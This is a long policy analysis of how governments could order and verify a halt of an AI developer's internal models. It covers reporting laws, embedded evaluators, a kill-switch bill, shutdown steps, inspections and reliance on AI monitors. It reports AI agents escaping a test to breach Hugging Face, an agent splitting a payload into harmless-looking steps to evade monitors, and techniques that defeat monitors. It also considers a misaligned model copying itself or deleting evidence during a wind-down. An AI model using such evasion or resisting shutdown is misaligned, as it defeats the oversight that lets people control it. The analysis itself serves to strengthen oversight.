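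Officials also can't easily check the information they receive. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that California would have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions to find violations. SB 53 prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk and protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. An engineer whose job is different, but who noticed colleagues still using a halted model, might not be protected.

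Kwon and Casper suggest several remedies, including continuous logs that regulators could inspect. Of these, logs would help most in a halt because they would show what was happening that day. But regulators would need staff who could interpret them, and a new state office may not have any.

### What would a better report contain?

Two groups of researchers have proposed what developers should put in their reports. Delaney and colleagues, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, designed a single format that would satisfy the rules in California, New York and the EU. The developer would describe its safeguards on internal use and the risks that remain, and argue that the model is safe to use. It would write a new report whenever it began using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. The length would depend on how much had changed, so a quarterly report on a familiar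 model could mostly confirm the previous one.

This would make officials much more likely to hear about a new model while it was still internal. However, Delaney and colleagues say that reports can generally focus on the most capable or riskiest model. That makes sense for assessing risk, but a government planning a halt would also want to know about the slightly weaker models that staff could switch to.

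Charnock and colleagues propose that developers disclose information about capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance every 90 days or whenever internal use changes significantly, and they openly acknowledge the proposal's drawbacks.

On capabilities, a developer would report how its internal models differ from its public ones, how they score on tests of AI research, and what share of internal inference they use. Charnock and colleagues concede that these reports could reveal a new model to competitors well before its release. If rivals learned of a sudden increase in internal computing, they might also speed up their own research.

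Reports on usage would cover the tasks models do, how long they work without human direction, and how many changes to the training software a human expert reviews. These details could reveal valuable methods, such as where in training a company uses its models. Reports on safety mitigations would describe monitoring and how the company has tested it, which could show attackers or a misaligned model where the weaknesses are.

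Governance information covers prohibited uses, incident procedures and roughly how many employees have access. The drawbacks of publishing it are less obvious. A company that must publish whatever it finds may investigate its own practices less thoroughly. A company could also point to a competitor's weaker rules to defend its own.

Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of these drawbacks by publishing summaries and giving the details to regulators or trusted evaluators. That seems right for trade secrets, but developers would still have an incentive to avoid looking for problems, because they may fear a regulator's reaction as much as the public's.

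They left out the most important item for a halt, the total number of internal deployments active at any one time, because they judged it less important than what the models do and how the company monitors them. They expect much of the cost of reporting to come from building the initial inventory of internal models. A developer that adopted their proposal would therefore have a list it could hand over, even though its regular reports would not include it.

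### What evaluators can see and publish

Evaluators have so far learned more through voluntary agreements than regulators have through the law. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) sets out the terms of its study at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies gave METR access to internal models, the models' unedited reasoning, and private information about the companies' use and monitoring of AI. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one about all four.

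The companies could not veto the public report, which METR considers an improvement on earlier arrangements. But they decided which of their private information it could include, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions. Any company could also withdraw silently before approving the use of its information, so readers cannot tell whether a fifth company took part and left.

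METR acknowledges that its need for good relationships affected its decisions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither well supported nor very relevant, and it avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. These concessions were reasonable for a first attempt, and without them there might have been no report. But because of them, an official should not treat the absence of criticism of a company as evidence that it has no problem.

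The exercise covered February 16 to March 16, and METR published the results in May. By then they were too old to show which models were running, and METR expected the risks to grow substantially within months. It tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

Evaluators who stay inside a company can keep up with its internal use better. In *An update on independent evaluators*, published on October 15, Anthropic said that six METR staff had employee-like access, and compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

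Some evidence already suggested that this kind of access works. Charnock and colleagues report that earlier in 2026, METR's David Rein spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic could hardly have disclosed these in its written reports, since it did not know about them.

OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. A delay would matter little for a study of how models behave, but even two weeks could make a report useless if it was about a model that staff were still using after a halt.

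The federal government has also obtained promises from companies. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to create internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. These deadlines implement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the law firm Arnold & Porter describes in *What's In A Name?* (2026) as a set of voluntary commitments signed on September 29.

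The standards are still unwritten, so it is unclear what the auditors will examine or may publish. The standards could require each company to keep an inventory of its running models and let the auditors check it. This would be more useful in a future halt than another general report on risk, and the auditors would not need to publish the inventory.

### A bill to require an off switch

A bill in Congress would require companies to be able to stop their models. Rep. Ted Lieu's office announced it on July 23 in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), and the U.S. House of Representatives lists it as H.R. 9917. Lieu said in August that Congress needed to pass the bill this year, and Spangler still described it as a proposal in late September.

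Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the Department of Homeland Security would require covered companies to be able to stop inference, cut off users and shut down a model. It would also consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing a model down or moving work to an earlier version. After a serious incident, the department could order a company to stop inference, cut off users or shut down the model. The company would have to preserve the weights and activity records, warn the model's users, and confirm that it had complied. The department would then have to verify compliance through an audit, an inspection or other evidence. Disobeying an order could cost $20 million a day, while New York's largest penalty for a first violation is $1 million.

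This bill is the only one of these measures designed for something like a halt, but it was written mainly for products. It covers a company only if the company offers its technology to third parties and earns at least $500 million a year from it. Safe Superintelligence would be exempt while it sold nothing. Anthropic's products would bring it under the bill, which would then probably also cover Model 2 if the computing power used to develop that model cost more than $100 million. The wording leaves some room to argue that the bill covers only models on sale.

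The bill's definition of an incident excludes anything that happens during "structured testing". That could exclude some of the AI models' hacks of other companies that Lieu has cited as the reason to pass the bill quickly. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, notes that OpenAI was evaluating its agents' hacking abilities when they broke into Hugging Face, so OpenAI could argue that the incident was part of a test. The government could reply that the test ended when the agents escaped, but it would be better to settle this in the bill's text than during an emergency.

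The bill does not explicitly require an inventory either, so a company could show that it can shut down its main inference service and still miss copies running elsewhere.

### The case for limiting disclosure

Developers have good reasons not to publish everything about internal use. Kwon and Casper accept that companies invest heavily in how they build and test their models, and that a government could leak this information through a security breach or a public-records request. To reduce this risk, both state laws exempt internal-use summaries from public-records requests and restrict which officials can read them. Developers can also redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish.

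Trade secrets are a reason for confidentiality but a weak reason to keep regulators uninformed. Kwon and Casper point out that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has inspectors at nuclear plants who have real-time access to monitoring data, and that drug companies give regulators detailed plans before a trial begins. OpenAI and Anthropic both expressed support for New York's law, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, which suggests they find confidential summaries acceptable.

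The security argument is stronger for an inventory. A list of where the weights are stored and who can read them would be very useful to a thief, and a small state office would probably protect it less well than the developer does. One solution is to leave the list with the company, let inspectors test it there, and require the company to hand it over when a halt order arrives.

Reports also go out of date quickly. Suppose a developer reports every 90 days and takes 30 days to prepare each report, which is about the delay in Anthropic's August risk report. The latest report would then always describe the company as it was 30 to 120 days earlier, or 75 days on average.

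A report this old can miss a model's entire period of internal use before release. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for 42 days before the company announced it. With a 30-day delay, a report could have reached officials during that time only if it covered events up to one of the first 12 days. If the reporting dates were random, the chance of that would be

12 ÷ 90 ≈ 13%.

Developers can fairly object to spending staff time on reports that are out of date when they arrive. That is a reason to give officials a current list when they need it, and the company needs such a list for its own security anyway.

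### What an official would know on the day of a halt

If the federal government ordered a halt today, officials would know which companies to call and the names of the models on sale. They might know of an internal model from a risk report, a news story or a whistleblower. They would probably not know how many copies were running, where, or which retrained variants staff were using.

California's confidential summaries of internal use might not help other governments. SB 53 lets the state pass incident and whistleblower reports to the federal government, but that provision does not mention the summaries. New York's law allows its office to share such summaries, but the first will not arrive until 2027. Narayan proposes sending confidential reports to other states through an existing platform for financial regulators.

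METR's staff at Anthropic could probably name the company's main internal models, and OpenAI's evaluators might know some of OpenAI's. At a developer without embedded evaluators, officials would have to rely on the company or its employees for this information, because sensors cannot yet identify internal use from outside.

Officials could still write an order without knowing the models' names. They could halt every model above a certain capability, or every model that can execute code, as OpenAI did in its own research clusters. The order could also require the company to produce a list of its models within hours, but the government would then rely on a list it had never seen and nobody outside the company had checked.

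## How would a stop be carried out and checked?

Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) explains that a strong AI system runs on many machines at once, so a company would have to stop it in several places. Refusing new internal requests might take minutes, but ending every agent, removing the weights from every machine and proving to an outsider that this was done would take much longer.

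### Which models does the order cover?

Suppose a government orders a company to halt Model M because M speeds up AI research too much. The company also has four related models. The table compares three versions of the order and shows which of the four models each version would cover. The scores, from a test of 200 research tasks, are invented.

| Model | How staff made it | Score | Order naming M | Order covering M and all models made from its weights | Order covering scores of 60 or more |
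|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | The original | 64 | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| M-Code | Fine-tuned M on the company's code | 66 | Missed | Covered | Covered |
| M-Lite | Compressed M to run on fewer chips | 61 | Missed | Covered | Covered, narrowly |
| S | Trained a small new model on M's answers | 57 | Missed | Missed | Missed, narrowly |
| N | Saved a snapshot of the next model | Not tested | Missed | Missed | Unknown |

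An order that named only M would let staff keep using M-Code, which does better than M on the test. Extending the order to everything made from M's weights would cover M-Code and M-Lite, but not S, which was trained on M's answers and shares none of its weights.

A capability level avoids the question of ancestry, but 200 tasks are too few to settle close cases. For a model that solves about 60% of the tasks, the standard error, a measure of how much the score varies by chance, is

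√(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.035,

or 3.5 points. M-Lite is one point above the line and S is three points below it, so either could be on the wrong side by luck. With 2,000 tasks, the error would fall to 1.1 points. The score also depends on how the testers run the model. S might pass 60 if they let it try each task several times, so the order would have to fix the amount of inference per task.

The developer could run the test fastest but would benefit from a low score. A government body such as the UK AI Security Institute would be more independent, but it would need access to models it may not know exist. Either would have to run the halted models to test them, so the order would need an exception for testing.

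A model's cost is easier to establish than its capability. The AI Kill Switch Act, the U.S. House of Representatives bill described earlier, covers systems developed with computing power worth more than $100 million. If M cost that much and its training counts toward the cost of its descendants, the threshold would also cover M-Code and M-Lite. It might not cover S, because training a small model on another model's answers can cost far less. A cost threshold would also cover expensive older models that the company may need as replacements.

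The most practical order would probably name M, include every model made from its weights, and bar staff from using S, N and other recent models until each had tested below the limit. This would give the company a reason to test them quickly. An official would still need the authority to settle disputed cases within hours.

### The steps of a stop

Staff would first turn the order into a list of file fingerprints, model names and job labels that software can match. Anything missing from the company's inventory would also be missing from this list.

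| Step | What it stops | What it misses | How easily staff can reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| List the models covered | Nothing yet | Models and copies that nobody recorded | By editing the list |
| Freeze new jobs | New jobs that would load the model | Running jobs, and machines outside the scheduler | By changing a setting |
| Refuse requests at the gateway | Sessions, scripts and agents that use the gateway | Copies that researchers load directly | By changing a setting |
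| Revoke credentials | Other routes to the model, and agents' access to other systems | Temporary passes that have not expired | Slowly, by issuing new credentials |
| End running agents | The agents on the list | Unlisted agents, and jobs that agents launched elsewhere | By restarting from saved records, if any exist |
| Unload the weights | Further output from those machines | Copies on the machines' own disks | In seconds or minutes |
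| Lock the stored copies | Reloading the model from those files | Unlisted or stolen copies | Depends on who holds the keys |

Staff have to freeze new jobs early because the software that runs a service usually keeps a set number of copies running and replaces any that stop. If staff ended the copies without changing that setting, the cluster would start new ones.

Closing the gateway would have the largest immediate effect. An agent needs a new output from the model before each action, so it stalls when the gateway refuses its next request. But commands it has already given keep running, and a training job it launched an hour earlier could run for days. Some programs switch to another model when a request fails, so staff would have to check that the order doesn't cover the replacement too.

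Revoking an agent's credentials may not end its access immediately, because many systems issue temporary passes that a service accepts until they expire, without checking with the issuer again. An agent with a one-hour pass could keep using that service for up to an hour. In *When a frontier AI model breaks the law, who is accountable?*, the security company Forescout recommends short-lived credentials that cannot leave the system they were made for. Revoking a shared credential also cuts off the people and programs using it for permitted work.

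Companies can already buy software that combines some of these steps. Axios describes Agent Kill Switch, a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft, which can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account. It then blocks the credentials the agent needs. MuleSoft says the stop holds even if the agent tries to evade it, but that presumably applies only to agents and credentials the product controls.

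After staff shut down the agents, the weights are still in the serving machines' memory. Unloading them helps only briefly, since the Kimi K2 figures show that machines can reload a trillion-parameter model in less than a minute. How long the halt lasts therefore depends mostly on how the stored copies are locked. The company can encrypt each copy so that it is useless without a secret key. If the company's own managers hold the key, they can end the halt whenever they like. Splitting the key between the company and an outside body would prevent either from restarting the model alone. Deleting the weights would be more final but would also destroy evidence.

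In 2024, the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed chips that would run only with a valid license. Withdrawing the license would stop every model on those chips, including unlisted copies and models that are still permitted. According to Axios, the think tank says current versions of the technology would need hardening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them.

### Ending agents at once or winding them down

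Closing the gateway cuts agents off mid-task. If an agent is moving the company's access rules to a new system and has deleted the old rules but not yet added the new ones, engineers might lose access to servers they need, or outsiders might gain it. An agent updating a monitoring program might have switched it off first, leaving other agents unmonitored.

Abrupt termination can also destroy records that investigators need. An agent's latest instructions, reasoning and half-finished files may exist only in a machine's memory until the session ends. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes how the company had to reconstruct what its agents had done. Advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, checked the main findings.

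A controlled wind-down would avoid much of this harm. Staff would freeze new jobs, then tell each agent to finish its current step, save its records and hand over anything incomplete. They would close the gateway at a deadline. But the agents would keep working until then. If 100,000 agents each produced 50 tokens a second for two more hours, the total would be

100,000 × 50 × 7,200 = 3.6×10^10 tokens.

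By METR's measure for GPT-5, that is between 4,500 and 45,000 eight-hour days of human work.

A wind-down also depends on the model's cooperation. If the model is misaligned, a warning gives it time to copy files, leave instructions for a later instance or delete evidence. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) recommends circuit breakers for accidents. These are automatic stops that people can reset quickly, like trading halts on stock exchanges. For systems that work against their operators, it recommends measures that people escalate deliberately and keep in place until they have verified that the threat is gone.

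Gruetzemacher draws the distinction for catastrophes, but it is also useful for a halt. Immediate termination is safer if the government distrusts the model, but a government that objects only to the pace of research can probably wait two more hours. METR judged that agents in early 2026 could not have withstood a determined effort by their company to shut them down, though it expected this to become less certain within months.

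Suspending the agents may be better than either method. An operating system can freeze a program without erasing its memory, so the agent takes no further action and its records survive. Engineers can then repair what it left half-finished, perhaps with help from a permitted model. Only agents that were changing live systems would need urgent attention. If these were 1% of the 100,000 agents, and an engineer needed 15 minutes to check each one, the work would take 250 hours, or five hours for a team of 50. Some tasks would still fail because their connections to other systems would time out. The company would also need to know which agents could change live systems. The records Forescout recommends would help, because they link each model to its identity, tools and network activity.

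### What have developers prepared?

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes five ways to restrict a model after release: blocking users, limiting how often they can use it, removing capabilities, forbidding certain uses and shutting it down. It recommends that developers decide in advance what would trigger each measure and who could order it, and that they arrange fallbacks for customers. It also urges developers to keep control of access to their models, which is harder with staff who can load the weights themselves.

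OpenAI now has a rule for stopping individual activities. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system flags a concern. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If both steps took the full 30 minutes, an agent could keep working for an hour after the system flagged the concern.

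The most useful part of the rule is the pause that follows an unresolved alarm. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings, and that a security tool had alerted it as early as June 27. OpenAI says its current system would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. It eventually wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures" for severe problems. These would save the time people take to decide, but a false alarm could cut off an agent in the middle of a delicate change.

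In Anthropic's test environments, a detector already ends tasks automatically, before anyone has reviewed the case. For everyday internal use, Anthropic is still building the controls on inference described earlier. It has also set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default, so an agent that staff missed would have fewer ways to reach the internet.

A stop triggered by suspicious behavior would depend on monitoring, and Anthropic's has not been reliable enough. In a test reported by Axios, the monitors had ten attempts to detect each of 40 specially designed attacks. They caught eight of the attacks every time and never caught 20 others. Those results come from a risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic has since expanded its monitoring. An order to halt a whole model would depend less on such monitoring, because staff would stop every instance whether or not it had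 misbehaved.

Under Google DeepMind's published plan, as reported in Axios' *Google DeepMind prepares for rogue AI agents* (2026), companies would first evaluate what agents do, then add monitoring and alerts. Later, they might need infrastructure that can limit an agent's access or shut it down in real time.

An outside group, Guidelight AI Standards, graded five developers on their published plans for containing an out-of-control model. Ray and Scott's *When AI Fails, Who Decides Whether to Pull the Plug?* reports that OpenAI came first with 3 points out of 5, mostly because it had paused work and described how. Anthropic and Meta scored lowest, and Guidelight found no evidence of any plan at Meta. Steven Adler, Guidelight's chief scientist and a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that a developer without a public plan is "winging it".

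Adler's conclusion may be too harsh, because a company can have a plan it has not published. Ray and Scott also cite a lawyer's warning that breaking a specific promise can lead to a deceptive-marketing claim. Developers could reduce that risk by giving their plans to regulators in confidence. But a plan also needs criteria for when to use it, and RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* finds no clear thresholds in the industry's safety frameworks for when losing control of a model should start an emergency response. Without them, a company with all the necessary tools could still spend hours deciding whether to use them.

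Practicing a stop would help a developer carry it out. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* describes two exercises in 2025 that simulated a loss of control at a frontier developer and showed that monitoring and response lagged well behind what models could do. In a simpler drill, the company could switch off one model on an ordinary afternoon, time each step and count the jobs still running an hour later.

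### How could an outsider check that the model is off?

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that the "rogue model" had been permanently deactivated, according to a reporter's notes in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #179 Part 2*. This was apparently the model that OpenAI's technical report describes as an internal research prototype, which the company never intended to release. "Deactivated" could mean that OpenAI had deleted the model's weights, or only that it had blocked requests for the model at its gateway. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that outsiders lack reliable ways to verify developers' safety and security claims.

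An inspector inside the company could test the halt one step at a time. Requests with old credentials should fail at the gateway, and the scheduler should reject any job that tries to load the model. The inspector could then pick machines at random and compare the weights in their memory with the model's listed fingerprints, and check the storage logs to see whether anyone had opened the locked files. Each test covers only one route to the model, so the inspector would need to run all of them.

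Under the Kill Switch Act, a company would have 48 hours to ask for an order to be reconsidered, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. If a technical defect caused a violation, the company could avoid a penalty by fixing it within 30 days of discovering it. This could encourage companies to report clusters they had missed, though a copy of the model might keep running for a month.

A single inspection shows only that the model was off at the time. Staff could reload it as soon as the inspectors left, or it could restart by accident. A script that runs once a month might not call the model until weeks after the halt, and an engineer restoring a damaged server from a backup could bring back the weights too. Gruetzemacher also warns that a hostile system might leave dormant copies on scattered devices and start again when people relaxed their controls.

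Repeated small inspections can find what one would probably miss. Suppose 30 of a company's 10,000 accelerators are running the halted model, and inspectors examine 100 at random. Their chance of finding at least one of the 30 is about

1 − 0.99^30 ≈ 26%.

After ten such inspections, the chance rises to

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%.

Inspections can verify a stop only if they are unannounced, because a few minutes' warning would be enough to unload the model's weights. Inspectors also need a complete list of the company's accelerators to sample from.

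Inspections should be most frequent in the first weeks, when forgotten scripts are most likely to turn up. They should continue throughout the halt, since staff may train new models on M's old output or add clusters that were not on the original list. Before lifting a halt imposed because of a fault in the model, the government would need evidence that the company had fixed the fault. Gruetzemacher warns that relaxing containment without removing the threat restores the conditions that made containment necessary.

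## What would stop working inside the developer?

Engineers could still write code without the model, though much more slowly. The systems that monitor AI agents and review their code might fail immediately, because they are largely AI too. Halting every capable model would therefore remove these safeguards along with the agents they monitor. Most of the safeguards might keep running if the developer halted only its newest model.

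### How much do developers depend on their models?

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic launched its coding agent, Claude Code. By the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

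The 80% share of lines may be too low, because Anthropic's records miss some of Claude's code and ordinary programs generated some of the remaining lines. The eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, as Anthropic acknowledges, because it is based on the number of lines and not their quality. When Anthropic polled 130 research staff in March, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. The company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

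These numbers don't measure how well engineers could work without the model. Suppose an engineer merged 100 lines a day in 2024 and now merges 800, of which at most 160 come from people or ordinary programs. People may be writing as much code by hand as in 2024, or hardly any. One Anthropic employee had written none for about five months.

Going back to 100 lines a day would cut output by seven-eighths, but Anthropic built and released models at that rate in 2024. Some of the lost output would be work that nobody would have done by hand. In April, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for one class of error, a job the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. A company could put off most work like that for a few months.

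Maintaining the existing code would be harder. At eight times the 2024 rate, an engineer merges two years' worth of code in three months. Someone who had to repair it without Claude might be reading it for the first time. Many Anthropic staff think Claude's code is now about as easy to understand and build on as their colleagues' code, which would help. But one employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore."

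OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has also given a figure of 80%. The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company’s code* says this could mean only that AI played some part in 80% of the coding work, and that this reading fits Brockman's remarks better. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that the company's average engineer generates 99% of output tokens with Codex. That figure compares Codex only with ChatGPT, so it doesn't show how much code engineers still write themselves.

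Johnston, Holtz and colleagues find in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that the median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as many tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025. But an agent can use many tokens on a failed attempt, so OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) is better evidence of how work is divided between agents and people. It reports that by September, agents could carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still set priorities and judged which results to pursue, and they would still be there after a halt.

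At Google, 75% of new code is AI-generated, up from 25% in 2024, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026). DataCenterNews adds that engineers approve this code. 404 Media's *Google Employees Internally Share Memes About How Its AI Sucks* reports complaints from some employees that the coding tools make their jobs harder. If these employees are typical, Google would lose less in a halt than one would expect from the 75% figure.

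### Work that slows and work that fails

The table describes a halt on all of Anthropic's capable models, for which the public evidence is best.

| Work | Who or what does it now | Effect of the halt |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code | Mostly Claude, with engineers directing it | Slows |
| Repairing broken systems | Engineers and Claude | Slows, sometimes badly |
| Investigating AI incidents | Mostly people | Slows |
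| Reviewing code changes | Claude and people | The automated part fails |
| Monitoring agents | Claude, with people reading a few cases | Almost all of it fails |
| Blocking agents' dangerous actions | AI classifiers, on the most autonomous uses | Fails if the order covers the classifiers |
| Limiting network traffic and access to weights | Ordinary software and two-person approval | Continues |

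Slow repairs can be dangerous. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs at Anthropic, Claude found the setting responsible in about two hours, which Anthropic says would normally have taken two to three days. A delay that long is expensive when a training cluster is failing, and it would leave the company exposed to unauthorized access if an access-control system broke.

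A halt might also prevent some breakdowns. Palazzolo reports in *The Unintended Consequences of Codex’s Comeback* that OpenAI employees were making so many code changes that they caused outages in the company's own systems. Such outages should become rarer if employees make fewer changes.

Losing the models would slow a developer's security response today, but it is becoming likely to make that response fail. In April, Anthropic wrote that people did most of the research into AI incidents and discussed it at least partly in person, so a team like that could continue without Claude. But OpenAI said in August that it expected models to "soon drive most security work", including defense against other models. Once that happens, a company that halted its models would have to respond to an attack with people who no longer did the job every day.

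If every code change has to wait for the automated review, stopping the model will hold up urgent security fixes. If changes can go through without the review, unchecked code will enter the systems the company relies on. Anthropic tested its automated reviewer on old changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai.

People could take over some of this. Anthropic said in April that people reviewed code before it entered shared codebases, and in June that human review had become a bottleneck. Mowshowitz reads the August risk report as implying that people no longer do most internal reviews. Even if that is right, engineers would have far fewer new changes to review once agents stopped writing them. The main problem would be the changes agents had already submitted, which engineers could leave unmerged until they had time to review them.

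### The monitors are AI too

Whether an order would shut off a company's monitoring depends on which models the company uses as monitors. According to the August report that Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic uses Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 to monitor agents, and Opus 4.8 to review code changes. Both are weaker than Mythos 5 and Model 2. An order naming only Mythos 5 and Model 2 would leave these monitors running, while an order covering every Claude model would shut them off.

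OpenAI described a different choice for monitoring its internal coding agents. Its main monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, which was its most powerful model at the time, though it also ran older models over the same sessions. The strongest model is likely to detect more, but a company that relies on it loses its best monitor when a halt covers that model.

People can't read everything that agents write. An agent producing 50 tokens a second writes 4.3 million a day. Someone who reads 250 words a minute gets through about 333 tokens a minute, or

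333 × 60 × 8 ≈ 160,000 tokens

in an eight-hour day. It would take 27 people to read the output of one agent. If they read only 1% of it, each person could cover about four agents.

People who read only a small sample can also miss misconduct that is spread over many steps. SecurityBrief describes an OpenAI coding agent that built a payload in small steps so that no single step looked obviously problematic.

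People could more realistically take over the second stage of monitoring. At Anthropic, this stage removes false alarms from the sessions a first model has flagged, leaving the 50 or so cases a week that researchers read. Mowshowitz reports that it cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185. If nearly all of the 50 cases are false alarms, researchers working without that stage would have to read very roughly

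50 × 185 = 9,250 cases a week.

Reviewing 9,250 cases at ten minutes each would take about 1,540 hours, or the work of 39 full-time people. Anthropic could afford this, and people might catch real problems that the second stage now discards. The second stage discarded most of the real problems in two of Anthropic's tests. But the reviewers would still need a model to pick out the 9,250 cases.

A developer would need less monitoring as its agents stopped, and eventually very little once all of them had. But agents can still do harm while they are winding down, or if staff have missed some. A developer that switched off its monitors too early might discover such agents only through the damage they did, as Anthropic did with its unlogged sub-agents. By the time staff searched the logs, an agent might have done something irreversible.

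Staff will also want to use fallback models, which need monitoring too. OpenAI's detectors may not be easy to reuse on these models, because a detector built for one model's internal activity will probably not work on another model without further training. Models weaker than Sol fall below OpenAI's threshold for this monitoring and may not have detectors ready.

### Have any interruptions tested this?

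OpenAI's pause in research inference came closest to a test of such a stop, and it showed that research could wait while people fixed the safeguards. But staff apparently kept their coding agents, so the engineers who redesigned the company's networks probably had AI help. The pause therefore didn't show how they would have managed the repairs without it.

The June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is even less informative because it didn't cover the Opus models, so Anthropic's monitors and code reviewer could keep working throughout. The order's most encouraging lesson may be that a government can stop a developer's strongest models without stopping those that the developer uses for monitoring and code review.

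Ordinary outages happen more often but are a poor comparison for a halt. They usually end within hours, and staff can do something else until the service returns. If agents and their monitors share a service, both stop together, so no agent runs unmonitored. But a halt could stop the model the monitors use while agents kept running on another. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published a study of how its internal work changed during an outage.

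US agencies had to phase out Claude in 2026. As in a halt, they had to find every program that called the model and move the work elsewhere. But a phase-out gives staff time to find replacements, and an agency can buy a model from another company. A developer might hesitate to do that because its engineers would be sending private code to a competitor. An agency is also unlikely to have thousands of AI agents building the next model while Claude monitors them.

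### Exempting safety work

One remedy is to let the halted model continue with a few named tasks, such as monitoring agents and reviewing code. This would preserve the best safeguards, and staff could set it up quickly because the systems already exist. The exemption is reasonable if the government is worried about the pace of research, but if it is worried that the model deceives people, the developer would be relying on its least trusted model to detect deception.

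Exemptions also tend to spread beyond their purpose. The setting that turned off Anthropic's biological filters for contractors was meant only for internal use, but it affected roughly 50,000 people, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. The Next Web explains that it also turned off the logging of anything the filters would have flagged. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of concerning misuse. Nobody had set out to abuse the exemption, but the missing records made it harder to notice how far it had spread.

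During a halt, staff would have stronger reasons to stretch an exemption for safety monitors. A monitor reads a transcript and gives a verdict, which is almost what a grader does in reinforcement learning, except that the grader's scores help train the next model. A team could label a grader as a safety monitor without changing much of its code. The order would therefore have to forbid any use of the monitor's verdicts in training, and someone would have to check where the verdicts went.

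Limiting what the exempt copies can do would help. A monitor needs to read transcripts and send alerts, but it doesn't need to write code, launch jobs or start other agents. A code reviewer can reject a change without being able to edit it. These limits would rule out security work in which the model attacks a system to find flaws, so each such job would need separate approval. Every exemption should also have an end date, or staff may forget why it exists.

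The cost of monitoring, roughly 20% of the inference being checked by OpenAI's estimate, gives inspectors another test. Suppose that after a halt, the developer in the earlier example runs permitted agents for 50,000 accelerator-hours a day. Its exempt monitors should then need about

0.2 × 50,000 = 10,000 accelerator-hours.

If they were using 30,000, the developer would have to explain the other 20,000. At the earlier rate of 10 million tokens an hour, those 20,000 could run about 46,000 instances of the halted model. OpenAI says the cost varies substantially between workloads, so a fixed limit of 20% would sometimes be too strict. A limit loose enough for every workload could let thousands of instances do something else.

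### Keeping an older model for safety

A developer can avoid exempting the halted model if an older one can do the same checks. Anthropic already works this way. In April, it reported that its Opus 4.6 monitor caught 94–97% of attempts at a hidden task in SHADE-Arena, a test of sabotage by AI agents, and 87% on a harder set of cases. The rate fell to 32% when testers buried the misconduct between two long stretches of harmless text, though Anthropic runs its monitor many times during a session, which should make this trick less effective in practice.

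In METR's three-week test of this monitoring, one strategy got past the monitor almost every time. Anthropic thought Mythos Preview was unlikely to discover and use such weaknesses without being told about them. That offers some reassurance for now, but less as the agents improve while the monitor stays the same.

A halt would partly solve this problem by removing the strongest agents. An Opus monitor can watch Opus agents more easily than it can watch Mythos 5. But an order based on capability could cover the older model too, especially if the limit were low. A developer should therefore agree with officials in advance on which model will be the monitor, keep its weights and prompts ready, and test it regularly against the agents it would have to watch.

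### Practicing without AI and keeping people who can repair the code

A company could find many of its hidden dependencies by taking the model away from one team for a day and recording what broke. A team that did this every quarter would lose at most one working day in about 65, or 1.5% of its time. The company would need to stop the team's agents before switching off their monitors, or the agents would run unmonitored, which is the danger the exercise is meant to prepare for.

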